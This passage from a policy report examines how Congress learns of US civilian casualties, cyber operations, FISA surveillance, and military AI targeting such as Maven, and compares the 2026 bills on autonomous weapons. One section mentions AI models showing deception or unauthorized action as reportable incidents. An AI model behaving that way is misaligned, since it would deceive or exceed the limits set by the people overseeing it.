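| Yemen Data Project | At least 238 | 467 | The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) |

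The official count is between 64% and 74% of the independent ones. The gap may narrow, because 15 more incidents in Yemen were still being assessed. The methods also differ. The Pentagon had intelligence and planning records that nobody else could see, but its investigators did not visit any of the three sites or interview witnesses because, they said, the area was contested. Mwatana visited several strike locations and conducted 59 interviews for a study that also covered the earlier US campaign under President Biden.

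Even so, the report brought the official count much closer to outside estimates. Before it, US forces had confirmed only 13 civilian deaths in Yemen, while Airwars' *US Forces in Yemen* put the likely toll since 2002 at 443 to 642. The legal duty to list incidents seems to have led the government to admit deaths it had not disclosed voluntarily.

The report also looks careless. Its table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured at a migrant detention center in Saada, but the text below reverses the two numbers. The total of 153 matches only the table. The cost statement on the cover has the same date and reference number as the one in the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025), which covers 2024. The date, April 4, 2025, is two days before the first of the three strikes. The public account of those strikes gives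 no separate figures for women and children, and it describes the authority for each strike with the same stock phrase about a "declared hostile force".

The Pentagon reported no civilian casualties from the boat strikes. The Intercept says that US forces killed more than 120 civilians in those attacks in 2025, and that an officer said in a classified briefing that some of the people killed in the first strike may have been victims of human trafficking. The Pentagon's definition of civilian casualties excludes anyone who lost civilian protection "by engaging in hostilities". The Pentagon does not say in its report whether it applied that definition to the people on the boats. If it did, the administration would be treating the dead as participants in hostilities after telling Congress that the strikes were not hostilities. The word has different meanings in war powers law and the law of war,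 but together these positions would exempt the strikes from the legal limit on hostilities and exclude the dead from the civilian casualty count.

The report on the Iran war will be much harder to write. It is not due until May 1, 2027, fourteen months after the school in Minab was hit, and the Pentagon has cut the staff who would assess the evidence. In May 2026 Admiral Cooper told senators there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions". In August, Senator Jack Reed's office complained in its *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* that the Pentagon still had not submitted a separate account of Minab. An official who spoke to The Intercept expected the backlog to last several years. Long delays have happened before, as when the 2025 report added eight deaths from a January 2018 raid in Iraq.

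Congress has also asked for casualty figures sooner. According to CIVIC, the 2023 amendment on attacks requires a report within 48 hours, including the number of civilian and combatant casualties. Such early numbers will often be wrong, so they can't replace a later investigation.

### Cyber operations and cyber weapons

Congress created the cyber notices in 2017. Under section 395 of the U.S. Code, a military cyber operation is sensitive if officials rate any of these risks as medium or high:

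- harm beyond the intended target
- a gain or loss of intelligence
- political retaliation
- detection, when the operators meant to stay hidden

An operation also counts if it actually causes medium or high collateral effects, or if the secretary considers notice appropriate. It must be aimed at a foreign country or terrorist organization that US forces are not openly fighting, and it can be offensive or defensive.

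Section 396 covers cyber capabilities intended as weapons. The secretary must report each use of an approved weapon within 48 hours. The secretary must also report each quarter on the combined results of reviews of whether such weapons are lawful under international law. Section 396 has no exception for enemies the United States is openly fighting, so using a cyber weapon against Iran during the war required notice under this section but not under section 395, which has that exception.

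Neither section specifies what a notice must contain, but section 484 lists what the quarterly briefings must cover. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials must describe all offensive and significant defensive operations, including secret ones, and name the command involved. They must also explain the legal authorities, the main operational challenges and the readiness of the cyber forces.

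The reports became more important in 2018, when Congress classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities, which need no presidential finding. The legislators who negotiated the change complained that the executive branch had "squandered years" debating the matter, and that the Pentagon could propose only operations it could conduct openly. The change gave the military more freedom to act in secret, but Congress kept its right to be notified. The intelligence committees may be less informed as a result, because the notices go to the defense committees. The research service suggested that Congress examine whether the intelligence committees are told enough.

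No public record shows how many notices the Pentagon sends or how accurate its ratings are. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a summary of selected provisions, lists no change to these duties.

### How far the cyber rules fit AI targeting

Cyber operations posed a problem for Congress much like the one AI poses now, because software can do something trivial or something dangerous. Section 395 requires notice based on what an operation might damage, reveal or provoke, rather than on a definition of dangerous code. Planners estimate these effects anyway, so a notice should take little extra work. Section 396 covers an earlier stage, the legal review of a weapon. The quarterly briefings include offensive operations that nobody rated as sensitive, which gives the committees a chance to spot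 ratings that look too low.

Copying these sections word for word would miss most AI targeting. Maven recommends targets, but a missile does the damage, so the software would probably not count as a weapon that needs a legal review. Section 395's exception for operations against enemies the United States is openly fighting would also exclude the whole Iran campaign. The exception makes some sense for cyber operations, because one of their main dangers is starting a conflict, and in an acknowledged war the conflict has already started. But the danger that software will pick the wrong building is at least as great during a war.

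Risk estimates can be an unreliable trigger for notices about AI because they may rely on the same faulty data as the operation. At Minab, an estimate based on the same outdated data as the target coordinates could have shown a naval building with few civilians nearby, and so a risk too low to require notice. Section 395 partly guards against this by also covering operations that turn out to cause serious collateral effects. But that works only if someone investigates the result, and the military's record in Yemen suggests that an investigation can take more than a year.

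The biggest difference between cyber operations and AI targeting is volume. A cyber operation usually has a plan, a commander and an identifiable beginning and end. Analysts may consult a targeting system thousands of times a day, and it is unclear whether one "use" is a query, a recommendation or a strike. The Pentagon's sworn declaration about Grok described 2,000 targets in 96 hours. If each target required a notice, the committees would receive 500 a day, or 25 a day if planners rated only one in twenty as sensitive. Software could write the notices, but committee staff would still have to read them and could easily miss a serious case.

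The quarterly part of the model carries over to AI much better. A periodic report can cover thousands of uses and show how often officers rejected a recommendation or how often a target turned out to be wrong, but the military would have to keep those records. The Department of War Inspector General (2026) found that, by the end of fiscal 2025, the department had not fully achieved any of the 11 objectives in its plan to reduce civilian harm. The inspector general also noted that the military had stopped funding a database that tracks civilian harm, according to The Intercept (2026).

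## Reports on surveillance and on AI in intelligence agencies

Spy agencies collect and search far too many messages to notify Congress each time, so legislators have long depended on periodic reports. The main law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, governs most spying on communications inside the United States. Its reporting rules are stricter than those for military operations, and judges help enforce them. Yet from 2006 to 2013 the NSA relied on a secret interpretation of FISA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

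### The reports FISA requires

Under the original law, the government can wiretap someone only after showing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2008 Congress added section 702, which covers surveillance of foreigners abroad. Under that section, the court approves rules and categories of intelligence once a year, and the agencies choose the individual targets. US phone and internet companies must hand over the targets' messages, including their messages with Americans. Agencies can later search this collection for an American's name or phone number without a warrant. These searches, called *queries*, are the most disputed part of the program.

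Every six months the attorney general reports to the intelligence and judiciary committees of both chambers on how the government has used FISA. Since 2008 the attorney general has also had to send them any court opinion that interprets the law in a significant way, along with the government's legal arguments, within 45 days.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the spy agencies, publishes figures every year. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), agencies report every violation of the section 702 rules that they identify to the court and, twice a year, to Congress. A 2024 law added further checks:

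- The Justice Department must audit every FBI query about an American within 180 days.
- The FBI must give Congress annual query statistics and, after a declassification review, publish them.
- The FBI must generally tell members of Congress when it searches for their names.
- Certain members and their staff may attend the court's proceedings.

Few of these checks existed when the NSA was collecting phone records in bulk, but the duty to inform four committees did.

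### The secret reading of section 215

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, let the government demand "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. The NSA had been collecting phone records since 2001 under the program that officials disclosed to only a few congressional leaders. In May 2006 the surveillance court began authorizing that collection under section 215. Every day, phone companies had to supply the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not their content. The government argued that all the records were relevant because analysts could not know in advance which ones would reveal a terrorist's contacts.

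The intelligence and judiciary committees received classified reports and briefings on the NSA's phone records program, but they had no better source than the NSA itself, and some of its information was wrong. In early 2009 the government admitted to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the NSA had been checking new records each day against a list of nearly 18,000 phone numbers, of which only about 2,000 met the required standard of suspicion. The court's judges had renewed the program for almost three years on the basis of a false description.

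Other members of Congress received less information. Before votes to renew section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the Justice Department wrote a short classified paper on the program and asked the intelligence committees to let every member read it. Both committees did so in 2010. In February 2011 the Senate committee invited all senators to read an updated version in its offices. The House committee sent no such invitation, although officials held closed briefings. Dozens of House members had taken office only that January, so they had missed the 2010 offer too. On May 26, 2011, the House voted 250 to 153 to renew the provision for four years, and the Senate agreed. That day Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned that when Americans learned how the government had interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry", but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining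 why.

Public statistics did not show how many people's records were covered. The Justice Department's report for 2012 accurately listed 212 applications for business records, but a single order could cover every customer of a phone company.

At a public hearing on March 12, 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly". Wyden had sent him the question the day before, and Wyden's staff later offered Clapper a chance to correct the answer. Clapper did not correct it publicly until after the Guardian published one of the court's orders that June. He first told NBC that he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could, then wrote to the committee that he had been thinking of a different program. These explanations are hard to reconcile. Committee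 members who knew about the program could have recognized the answer as false when he gave it, but they could not lawfully say so in public.

In August 2013 a surveillance court judge found that Congress had approved the program by renewing section 215. She reasoned that Congress is presumed to know how courts and agencies read a law when it renews the text unchanged, and that members had been offered the facts. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in May 2015, because many members and the whole public had been unaware of the program. It ruled that the statute had never authorized the collection. The appeals court had the better argument. Members who skipped the reading room bear some blame, but inviting them to read a secret paper they could not discuss with voters is a poor substitute for a public debate over what a law means.

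The duty to hand over significant opinions had another gap, because it depends on judges writing them. The court did not fully explain why section 215 allowed bulk collection until the August 2013 opinion, seven years after it had approved the program. Congress ended the program in 2015 and required the government to review significant opinions for public release.

AI could allow the same kind of evasion. For instance, if officials secretly decided that a search by software is not a "query", they could report every query and still leave out most searches.

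### What the published figures count

ODNI's latest figures cover 2025. "Americans" here includes permanent residents and some US companies and associations.

| Figure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 | Estimated foreign people or groups abroad |
| FBI queries about Americans | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 | Different search terms, from December to November |
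| Content queries about Americans by the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 | Different search terms used or, for the NSA, approved |
| NSA queries about Americans in data such as call records | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 | Every search, including repeats |

The number of section 702 targets rose 20% in 2025. The court approved collection on international drug trafficking that April, but ODNI does not say how much of the increase came from that. If the agencies don't know that two email addresses belong to one person, they count two targets.

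The FBI's query total rose 34%, which ODNI describes as a slight increase. The total is still a small fraction of the 119,383 queries the FBI made in 2022, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on a community news site. The FBI attributes much of the fall since 2022 to tighter controls. Its staff must now choose to include section 702 data in a search, write down a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer.

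Part of the longer-term decline comes from a change in counting. ODNI writes that its methodology "does not change", but explains in the same document that, beginning with the report for 2022, the FBI no longer counted repeated queries. Under the old method, that year's total was about 204,000. The rules can also inflate the numbers. If FBI staff run 50 searches as a batch and only one concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50.

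The query total for 2024 may be too low. That year, Justice Department lawyers found that a filter in an FBI system let staff pick out messages involving a particular person without logging a query. The error wasn't necessarily an attempt to hide these searches, but it shows how much the total depends on what engineers and lawyers count as a query.

The figures also do not show how many Americans' messages the agencies hold, although Wyden and others have asked for an estimate since 2011. Some of the numbers need explaining. For example, ODNI's summary lists 113 queries that the FBI ran in 2024 to find evidence for court cases, but says that staff opened the results of 114.

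### Section 702 after June 2026

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, along with the rest of Title VII of FISA, but collection under it continues. Congress had set Section 702 to expire on April 20 and then extended it by ten days. On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that added a requirement for written FBI statements about searches for Americans (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The Senate declined to take up the bill and instead passed a 45-day extension, which the House accepted the same day (The Washington Times, 2026).

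Members of Congress kept arguing over privacy. On June 5, seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block another renewal of the FISA surveillance program, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On June 11, the House failed to pass a short-term extension before leaving for recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

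Collection can continue because the law keeps existing court orders in force until they expire. The court approved the latest set on March 17, 2026, and the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that they last until March 2027. Companies must still comply with them. In 2008, when an earlier surveillance law had lapsed, Yahoo refused to hand over data, and the court ordered it to do so.

Title VII also continues to apply to these orders, and the court keeps its oversight powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The government therefore has little basis for dropping the section 702 reports before the orders expire. After that, it would generally need a separate court order for each target, which would be hard to manage with close to 350,000 targets.

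On June 6, the Republican chairmen of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees urged Rubio to have officials draft, if necessary, an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. Surveillance under such an order would not be subject to FISA's court review or statistical reporting. The agencies would still have to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" under the general rule, but the judiciary committees and the public would probably learn much less.

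Congress also held these votes without a public version of the court's March order. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked the administration to release it within 15 days, in a letter that Wyden read into the record on April 30. It was still unpublished in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Much more was public than in 2011, but voters again could not see how the court was interpreting the law that Congress was being asked to renew.

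In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore section 702. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but by November 18 negotiators had not decided whether to include it. More than 25 civil society groups opposed using the defense bill. They want agencies to get a warrant or other court order before searching for Americans' private messages. Officials reply that delay would endanger lives. The government says that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). That figure shows how useful the collection is, but it is little help in deciding whether searches for Americans need a warrant.

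### Searches by AI agents, and purchased data

The rules for counting queries are based on a person typing in a name or number and reading the results. An *AI agent*, a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, could search continuously. If an agent searched the content of messages for one American's email address every hour for a year, it would run 8,760 searches but add only one to the published total under the current rules. If it searched once for each of 40 nicknames, numbers and addresses for the same person, it would add 40. The total would therefore reveal little about how closely the government was watching anyone.

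Other searches might not be counted at all, because the total covers only terms that identify particular Americans. An analyst could ask a language model to list everyone in a set of messages who seems to be organizing a protest, and get back Americans' names without entering any of them. The analyst could also search for a foreign target and then ask the model who the target's American friends are. It is unclear whether that second request would count as a new query, and a similar question arose with the FBI's filter.

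The legal standard is also hard to apply to software. The person conducting a query must intend to find foreign intelligence and have a specific factual basis for expecting to find some. If an AI agent searches for a name without being told to, it is unclear whose intention matters. The rule for batches offers a partial answer, since an FBI lawyer must approve each batch and the FBI counts every search in it. But a lawyer can't review all of an AI agent's searches in advance, as with a list of 50 names, if the agent chooses each search based on the results of the last one.

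One advantage of software for oversight is that it can record every search it makes and every file it opens. ODNI already publishes how often FBI staff opened the results of searches connected to court cases, which was 245 of 1,081 queries in 2025. Counting the Americans whose information a system retrieved or described would be a better measure than counting search terms, but agencies would have to work out who is American, which can itself intrude on privacy.

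Government agencies buy location histories, browsing records and other personal data from companies called data brokers. These purchases involve no court order or reportable collection, and they don't appear in the section 702 figures. In a report declassified in June 2023, advisers to the director of national intelligence found that agencies held large amounts of such data and recommended that they catalog it. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden released in January 2024, the NSA confirmed that it bought records of domestic internet traffic.

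AI makes purchased data more revealing. An agency that combines a phone's movements with its owner's purchases may infer an illness, a religion or a secret meeting with a reporter, even though no broker sold it that fact. FISA's statistics have no category for such inferences. Defenders of these purchases argue that a ban would handicap only US agencies, because private companies and foreign governments can buy the same data, but that is not a reason for agencies to withhold reports on what they buy and how they analyze it. Proposals to limit the military's use of AI for domestic surveillance address part of the problem, and the groups that wrote to Congress in November want it to close what they call the data broker loophole.

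### What intelligence agencies report about their AI

Most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The White House budget office's April 2025 rules exempt the intelligence agencies and do not cover AI in national security systems, so the public inventories leave out the uses most relevant to this report.

President Biden filled part of this gap in October 2024 with a national security memorandum on AI. A framework issued with it banned some uses and required agencies to inventory "high-impact" ones every year. But the inventories went to the president's national security adviser, not to Congress. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum and told officials to review everything done under it. His order did not mention the memorandum, so its status depended on that review. A president can change or withdraw such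 a memorandum without a vote, just as Trump in 2019 ended the public report on strikes outside war zones.

The intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2023 provides for guidance on inventories of AI uses within intelligence agencies. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, which the Senate Intelligence Committee approved in May 2026, would build on that act. Section 702 of the bill is unrelated to section 702 of FISA.

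| Section of the bill | What it would require | Timing | What Congress would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 702 | A review of AI used in intelligence for lethal targeting | Within 180 days, once | A report to the intelligence committees, unclassified with an optional annex |
| 703 | Tracking of AI security incidents, and a review of AI agents' access to intelligence | 180 days for tracking, one year for the review | Nothing specified |
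| 705 | Reports on novel uses of AI that agencies are considering for the next year | Within 90 days, then every 180 days until October 2032 | Classified reports to the intelligence committees |
| 706 | Labels on AI outputs used in intelligence for lethal targeting | A policy within 60 days | Nothing specified |
| 711 | A ban, with waivers, on AI models found to have produced certain sexual abuse images | Seven days after a waiver | A notice to the intelligence committees |

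Section 705 would help Congress the most, because the committees would learn of novel uses while agencies were still considering them. Each report would have to cover the risks, the tests already done and those still needed. A use would count as novel if it was missing from an agency's inventory, broke a restriction in the inventory, or was "high-impact" under executive branch policy. But the executive branch could narrow its definition of "high-impact" and stop reporting some uses without asking Congress.

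The review of targeting would answer basic questions that legislators have been asking since Minab: which AI tools intelligence agencies use, for what tasks, and whether a person must check the output before agencies share it. It would also cover whether users are told which databases a tool can access and when its training data ends. But Congress would get only one report, and agencies may replace their models within months. That report would go only to the intelligence committees, although the armed services committees oversee the commanders who use the results.

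The labels would name the AI system, its task and an official who can answer questions. After a bad strike, investigators could tell more quickly whether software had contributed to the intelligence. The labels would have to stay visible to anyone who uses the data on an intelligence system, whichever agency they work for. The bill would no longer require them once the data moved to a system run by a military command.

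Section 703 comes closest to addressing automated searches. Under it, the director of national intelligence would have to consider requiring logs of every action an AI agent takes, and examine how to trace each action to a person with a security clearance. But the section defines agents as systems that can act directly on data or other services, so it would not cover a program that only gives advice. Agencies would have to track security failures, such as tampering or unauthorized access, but probably not cases in which an AI system worked as designed and wrongly linked an American to a foreign spy.

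The bill's AI provisions do not require agencies to count searches by AI agents or to report what AI infers about Americans from purchased data. The reports on novel uses might cover some of this, but they would be classified and would not go to the judiciary committees, which receive FISA's reports and would help write any new rules on searches.

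## Reports on military AI: what the law requires and what the 2026 bills propose

Congress has used its annual defense bills to set several requirements for the Pentagon to report on AI. The most specific ones cover autonomous weapons. None of them makes the Pentagon tell Congress when it starts using software such as Maven to help choose targets. Senators introduced bills in 2026 that would go further, and the Senate's draft of the next defense bill borrows heavily from one of them. The draft leaves out that bill's strongest clause, which would have let a single committee object to a weapon.

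### Duties already in force

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require manual control, so a commander can assess the area and launch a weapon that then works on its own. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before operational use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need".

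*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that most of the reporting duties Congress has imposed concern this directive. More recent duties concern AI in general.

| Law | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 NDAA | Changes to Directive 3000.09, with reasons | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2025 NDAA, section 1066 | Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver | Every year through 2029 |
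| Fiscal 2026 NDAA, section 1061 | Waivers of Directive 3000.09 | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA, section 1513 | Progress on security rules for AI suppliers | Once, by June 16, 2026 |
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA, section 1533 | Progress in assessing the AI models it uses | Within 30 days of each major milestone |
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA, section 1534 | Plans for isolated environments in which staff can try out AI | Once, by August 1, 2026 |
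| Fiscal 2026 NDAA, section 1535 | A policy for advanced AI, and an assessment of what adversaries are doing | Once, by January 31, 2027 |

Without section 1061, the Pentagon could wait until the next annual report to disclose that it had waived a review. A waiver notice must be in writing and unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. It must describe the weapon, explain the waiver and estimate how long the waiver will last. The law does not require a second notice if the waiver lasts longer than estimated. Basumallik and colleagues recommend closing that gap. They also warn that the annual reports might omit waivers from earlier years.

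A more basic weakness is that these duties depend on a policy the Pentagon can rewrite. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an updated version of the directive within 90 days, by September 3. In the same memorandum, he told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The Pentagon must explain any change to the defense committees. But if a new version stopped requiring senior review for some kind of weapon, the Pentagon would have to explain that only once. After that, it would have no review requirement to waive for those weapons, and so no waivers to report.

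### Why Maven falls outside the rules on weapons

Maven only recommends targets, so it does not count as an autonomous weapon. Its use in Iran therefore did not require a notice under any of the three laws tied to Directive 3000.09, regardless of how many targets it helped select.

Section 1533 comes closer to covering it. A Pentagon team must write a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and apply it to every "major" AI system by January 2028. A system is major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and it is used for more than research and testing. Maven very likely qualifies. The method must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles.

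Congress should therefore get a briefing on these assessments, but possibly not until almost two years after the first strikes on Iran. The assessments will concern the software itself and may reveal little about how officers relied on it in a particular campaign. The threshold of 500 users could also exclude some of the most powerful systems, which, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, might be available to only a few people. A tool that 40 officers use to find enemy leaders could matter more than a chatbot that thousands use to write memos, but this section would not require the Pentagon to assess the tool.

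The report due in January 2027 is much broader. A committee led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must propose how to adopt and govern advanced AI, including systems that approach human abilities in all areas. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and is required to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before the report is due. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee's plans. Such requests may matter more than the legal deadline, because it is harder for senior officials to hand the work to subordinates when members of Congress keep asking about it.

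Outsiders cannot readily check whether the Pentagon is meeting these duties. As of June 30, 2026, no public material showed whether the committee on advanced AI existed, although the deadline to set it up had passed on April 1. The Pentagon did not have to tell Congress or the public that it had set up the committee. It sends its waiver notices and annual reports on autonomous weapons to congressional committees, so the public depends on members to disclose them. The waiver notices should be easier to disclose than the annual reports, since their main text must be unclassified.

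### Gillibrand's bill: notice before use

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who questioned Hegseth in April about AI and targeting decisions, has proposed the widest set of duties. Her *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) would require the defense secretary to designate certain uses of AI as "high-consequence". These would have to include AI used "in support of lethal targeting decisions, including intelligence fusion or target recommendation", a description that fits Maven well. The list also covers nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons, analysis of people in the United States, and cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's own systems.

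A high-consequence use would need written approval from an official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. That official would have to ensure that the Pentagon had tested the system realistically, reviewed its legality and recorded the known ways it could fail. Operators would need clear procedures for overriding the system, and it would have to keep logs that investigators could use.

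The secretary would then notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before the "initial operational deployment of a category of high-consequence artificial intelligence application". The notice would describe the mission, the tests, the safeguards and the people accountable for decisions. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting the national security", the secretary could send it up to 48 hours after deployment, with an explanation. A similarly worded exception lets a president tell only eight leaders about a covert action. Congress has not defined that wording, and Gillibrand's bill doesn't define its own.

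The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, describes this duty as notice "before operational deployment", leaving out the bill's words "initial" and "category". Under the bill's text, one notice could cover every targeting system in a category. The Pentagon might also argue that it owes no notice for Maven, since the military was already using AI to support lethal operations in 2019. The summary also names the congressional defense committees as the recipients, but the bill names only the armed services committees, so the appropriations committees would not receive the notice.

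The bill would separately require companies that supply the most capable AI models to report incidents. They would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model, foreign attempts to access it, or tampering with its software or training data, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior, such as deception or unauthorized action. The Pentagon would then have another seven days to notify the armed services committees. Congress might therefore learn of a theft ten days after the company discovered it, and of deceptive behavior two weeks after discovery.

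These categories mostly concern security and the conduct of AI models, not harm to civilians. If software recommended a school as a target because its database was years out of date, it might have worked as designed, and the case would not clearly count as an incident. The secretary could still report it under an optional catch-all clause, but a secretary who wants to delay bad news, as Hegseth's advisers reportedly did over Minab, is unlikely to do so.

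### When the Pentagon would need a vote of Congress

Gillibrand's bill would ban autonomous weapons, with exceptions for purposes such as defending bases and ships against incoming attacks. Thirty days before fielding a weapon under an exception, the secretary would have to certify to the congressional defense committees that it met a list of conditions. The Pentagon would also have to certify semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected and, under the bill's definition, include ordinary "fire and forget" homing missiles. This requirement has no emergency exception, so the military would have to wait to field a new missile it needed urgently, even if the missile was no more autonomous than those already in use.

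For any other autonomous weapon, the secretary would need a joint resolution of Congress that named the weapon and its mission. The secretary's request would include a classified explanation of why existing weapons could not do the job, a legal opinion, and a plan to prevent unintended escalation. Approval would expire after three years.

As presidents now treat the War Powers Resolution, opponents of a war have to pass a law to stop it and must expect a veto. Gillibrand's bill would reverse that for new autonomous weapons by keeping each one out of use unless both chambers voted for it. Its fast procedures include a 20-day limit on committee delay and a ten-hour limit on Senate debate. However, only the Senate gets a privileged motion to force the approval resolution to the floor. House leaders who disliked a weapon or wanted to avoid the vote could probably leave the resolution on the calendar.

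### Coons and Reed's bill: 30 days to object

Chris Coons and Jack Reed are the top Democrats on the Senate subcommittee for defense spending and the Armed Services Committee, respectively. Their S. 4707, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), is more favorable to military AI. The bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize" the use of autonomy and AI where practicable, under "continuous and rigorous human oversight". It would also write into law much of the senior review that Directive 3000.09 now provides for. Each approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant", although AI suppliers may replace a model several times in that period.

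The clause on committee objections applies only to a weapon that "is not continuously monitored by a human operator". The secretary would first have to find that the weapon was safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and then notify the congressional defense committees. The weapon would be exempt from the bill's policy and review rules if "no congressional defense committee has objected" within 30 days. Any one of the four committees could therefore block the exemption, if the Constitution allows Congress to give a committee that power.

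Once 30 days had passed without an objection, the exemption would seem to leave the weapon with the least human supervision under fewer legal requirements than a closely supervised one. The bill's continuing test requirements apply only to systems covered by its general policy, and an exempt weapon would fall outside that policy. The bill's ban on lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" would still apply, but that phrase gives the Pentagon a lot of discretion.

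Coons and Reed would also require an annual report to the congressional defense committees until January 2037. It would cover "the administration of this section", with no list of required contents, so a short letter might satisfy the requirement.

Their bill would let the Pentagon waive an updated legal review for longer than a year during a conflict or for a "compelling national interest", without requiring it to notify Congress. But Elissa Slotkin's S. 4113 would require notice of waivers, as Congress already does for Directive 3000.09.

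| Bill | Trigger | Deadline | Recipients | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand | First deployment of a category of high-consequence AI | 15 days before | Armed services committees | 48 hours after, in extraordinary circumstances |
| Gillibrand | Security incident or worrying model behavior | 7 days after the Pentagon learns of it | Armed services committees | None |
| Gillibrand | Fielding a permitted autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon | 30 days before | Congressional defense committees | None |
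| Gillibrand | Fielding any other autonomous weapon | After Congress approves it by law | Armed services committees, then both chambers | None |
| Coons and Reed | Exempting a weapon that nobody continuously monitors | 30 days before the exemption | Congressional defense committees | None |
| Coons and Reed | Passage of a year | January 31, until 2037 | Congressional defense committees | None |

Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff introduced bills four days apart in June. Kelly's S. 4682, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), would set requirements for human judgment when autonomous weapons use force. Schiff's S. 4697, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would set design and safety rules for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Schiff's bill includes the Senate Intelligence Committee among the "appropriate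 committees of Congress". This is useful because an intelligence agency reportedly runs Maven, and neither Gillibrand's proposal nor Coons and Reed's would send that committee anything.

### What reached the Senate's defense bill

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a revised version of Coons and Reed's text into section 1647 of its fiscal 2027 NDAA, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The committee replaced the clause on objections with an exemption for weapons that home in on a target a person has individually chosen. This change removed a route for the Pentagon to exempt unsupervised weapons and a chance for the defense committees to block them.

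The committee's other changes were also mixed. It replaced "continuous and rigorous" human oversight with "appropriate" oversight, and it removed the mention of a warrant from a ban on using AI to track people in the United States. But it also dropped the wartime waiver of legal reviews and added a way for operators to report concerns about a weapon without fear of reprisal.

The most useful addition for Congress is a duty to keep records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" so that others can review a strike afterward. With such records for Minab, investigators could have checked whether software or an officer put the school on a list. But the duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and it does not by itself require anyone to send the records to Congress.

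It is also unclear whether section 1647 covers Maven. The section applies to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which seems to include software that recommends targets. Yet its list of exempt autonomous weapons includes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Read literally, this exemption makes little sense, since a system that is not a weapon cannot be an autonomous weapon, but Pentagon lawyers could still cite it to argue that decision-support software is exempt. Coons and Reed's bill has the same wording.

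Even if Maven is covered, the section uses peculiar criteria for its higher risk level. For a weapon, the level depends on the danger to human life, but for other AI it depends on whether the system uses private data or whether its failure would severely affect the Pentagon's mission. A targeting tool that led to civilian deaths without slowing the campaign might meet neither of the tests for other AI.

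Kelly also won an amendment in committee, and section 1647 contains the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" from the title of his bill. According to Small Wars Journal, his amendment would effectively override Trump's order to revise Directive 3000.09 by preventing the Pentagon from removing people from decisions to kill. A statute would bind the Pentagon in a way that its own directive doesn't, but the claim is slightly overstated because the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" already permits weapons that choose their targets after launch.

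The Senate text might also affect the Pentagon's duty to report waivers under section 1061, which Congress enacted last year. Basumallik and colleagues note that the text does not directly address the directive's waiver process, so it is unclear whether waivers would still be lawful. If they were not, the Pentagon would have no new waivers to report. It might instead seek flexibility through the new exemptions, but an exemption that applies automatically to a whole class of weapons involves no individual decision to report to Congress.

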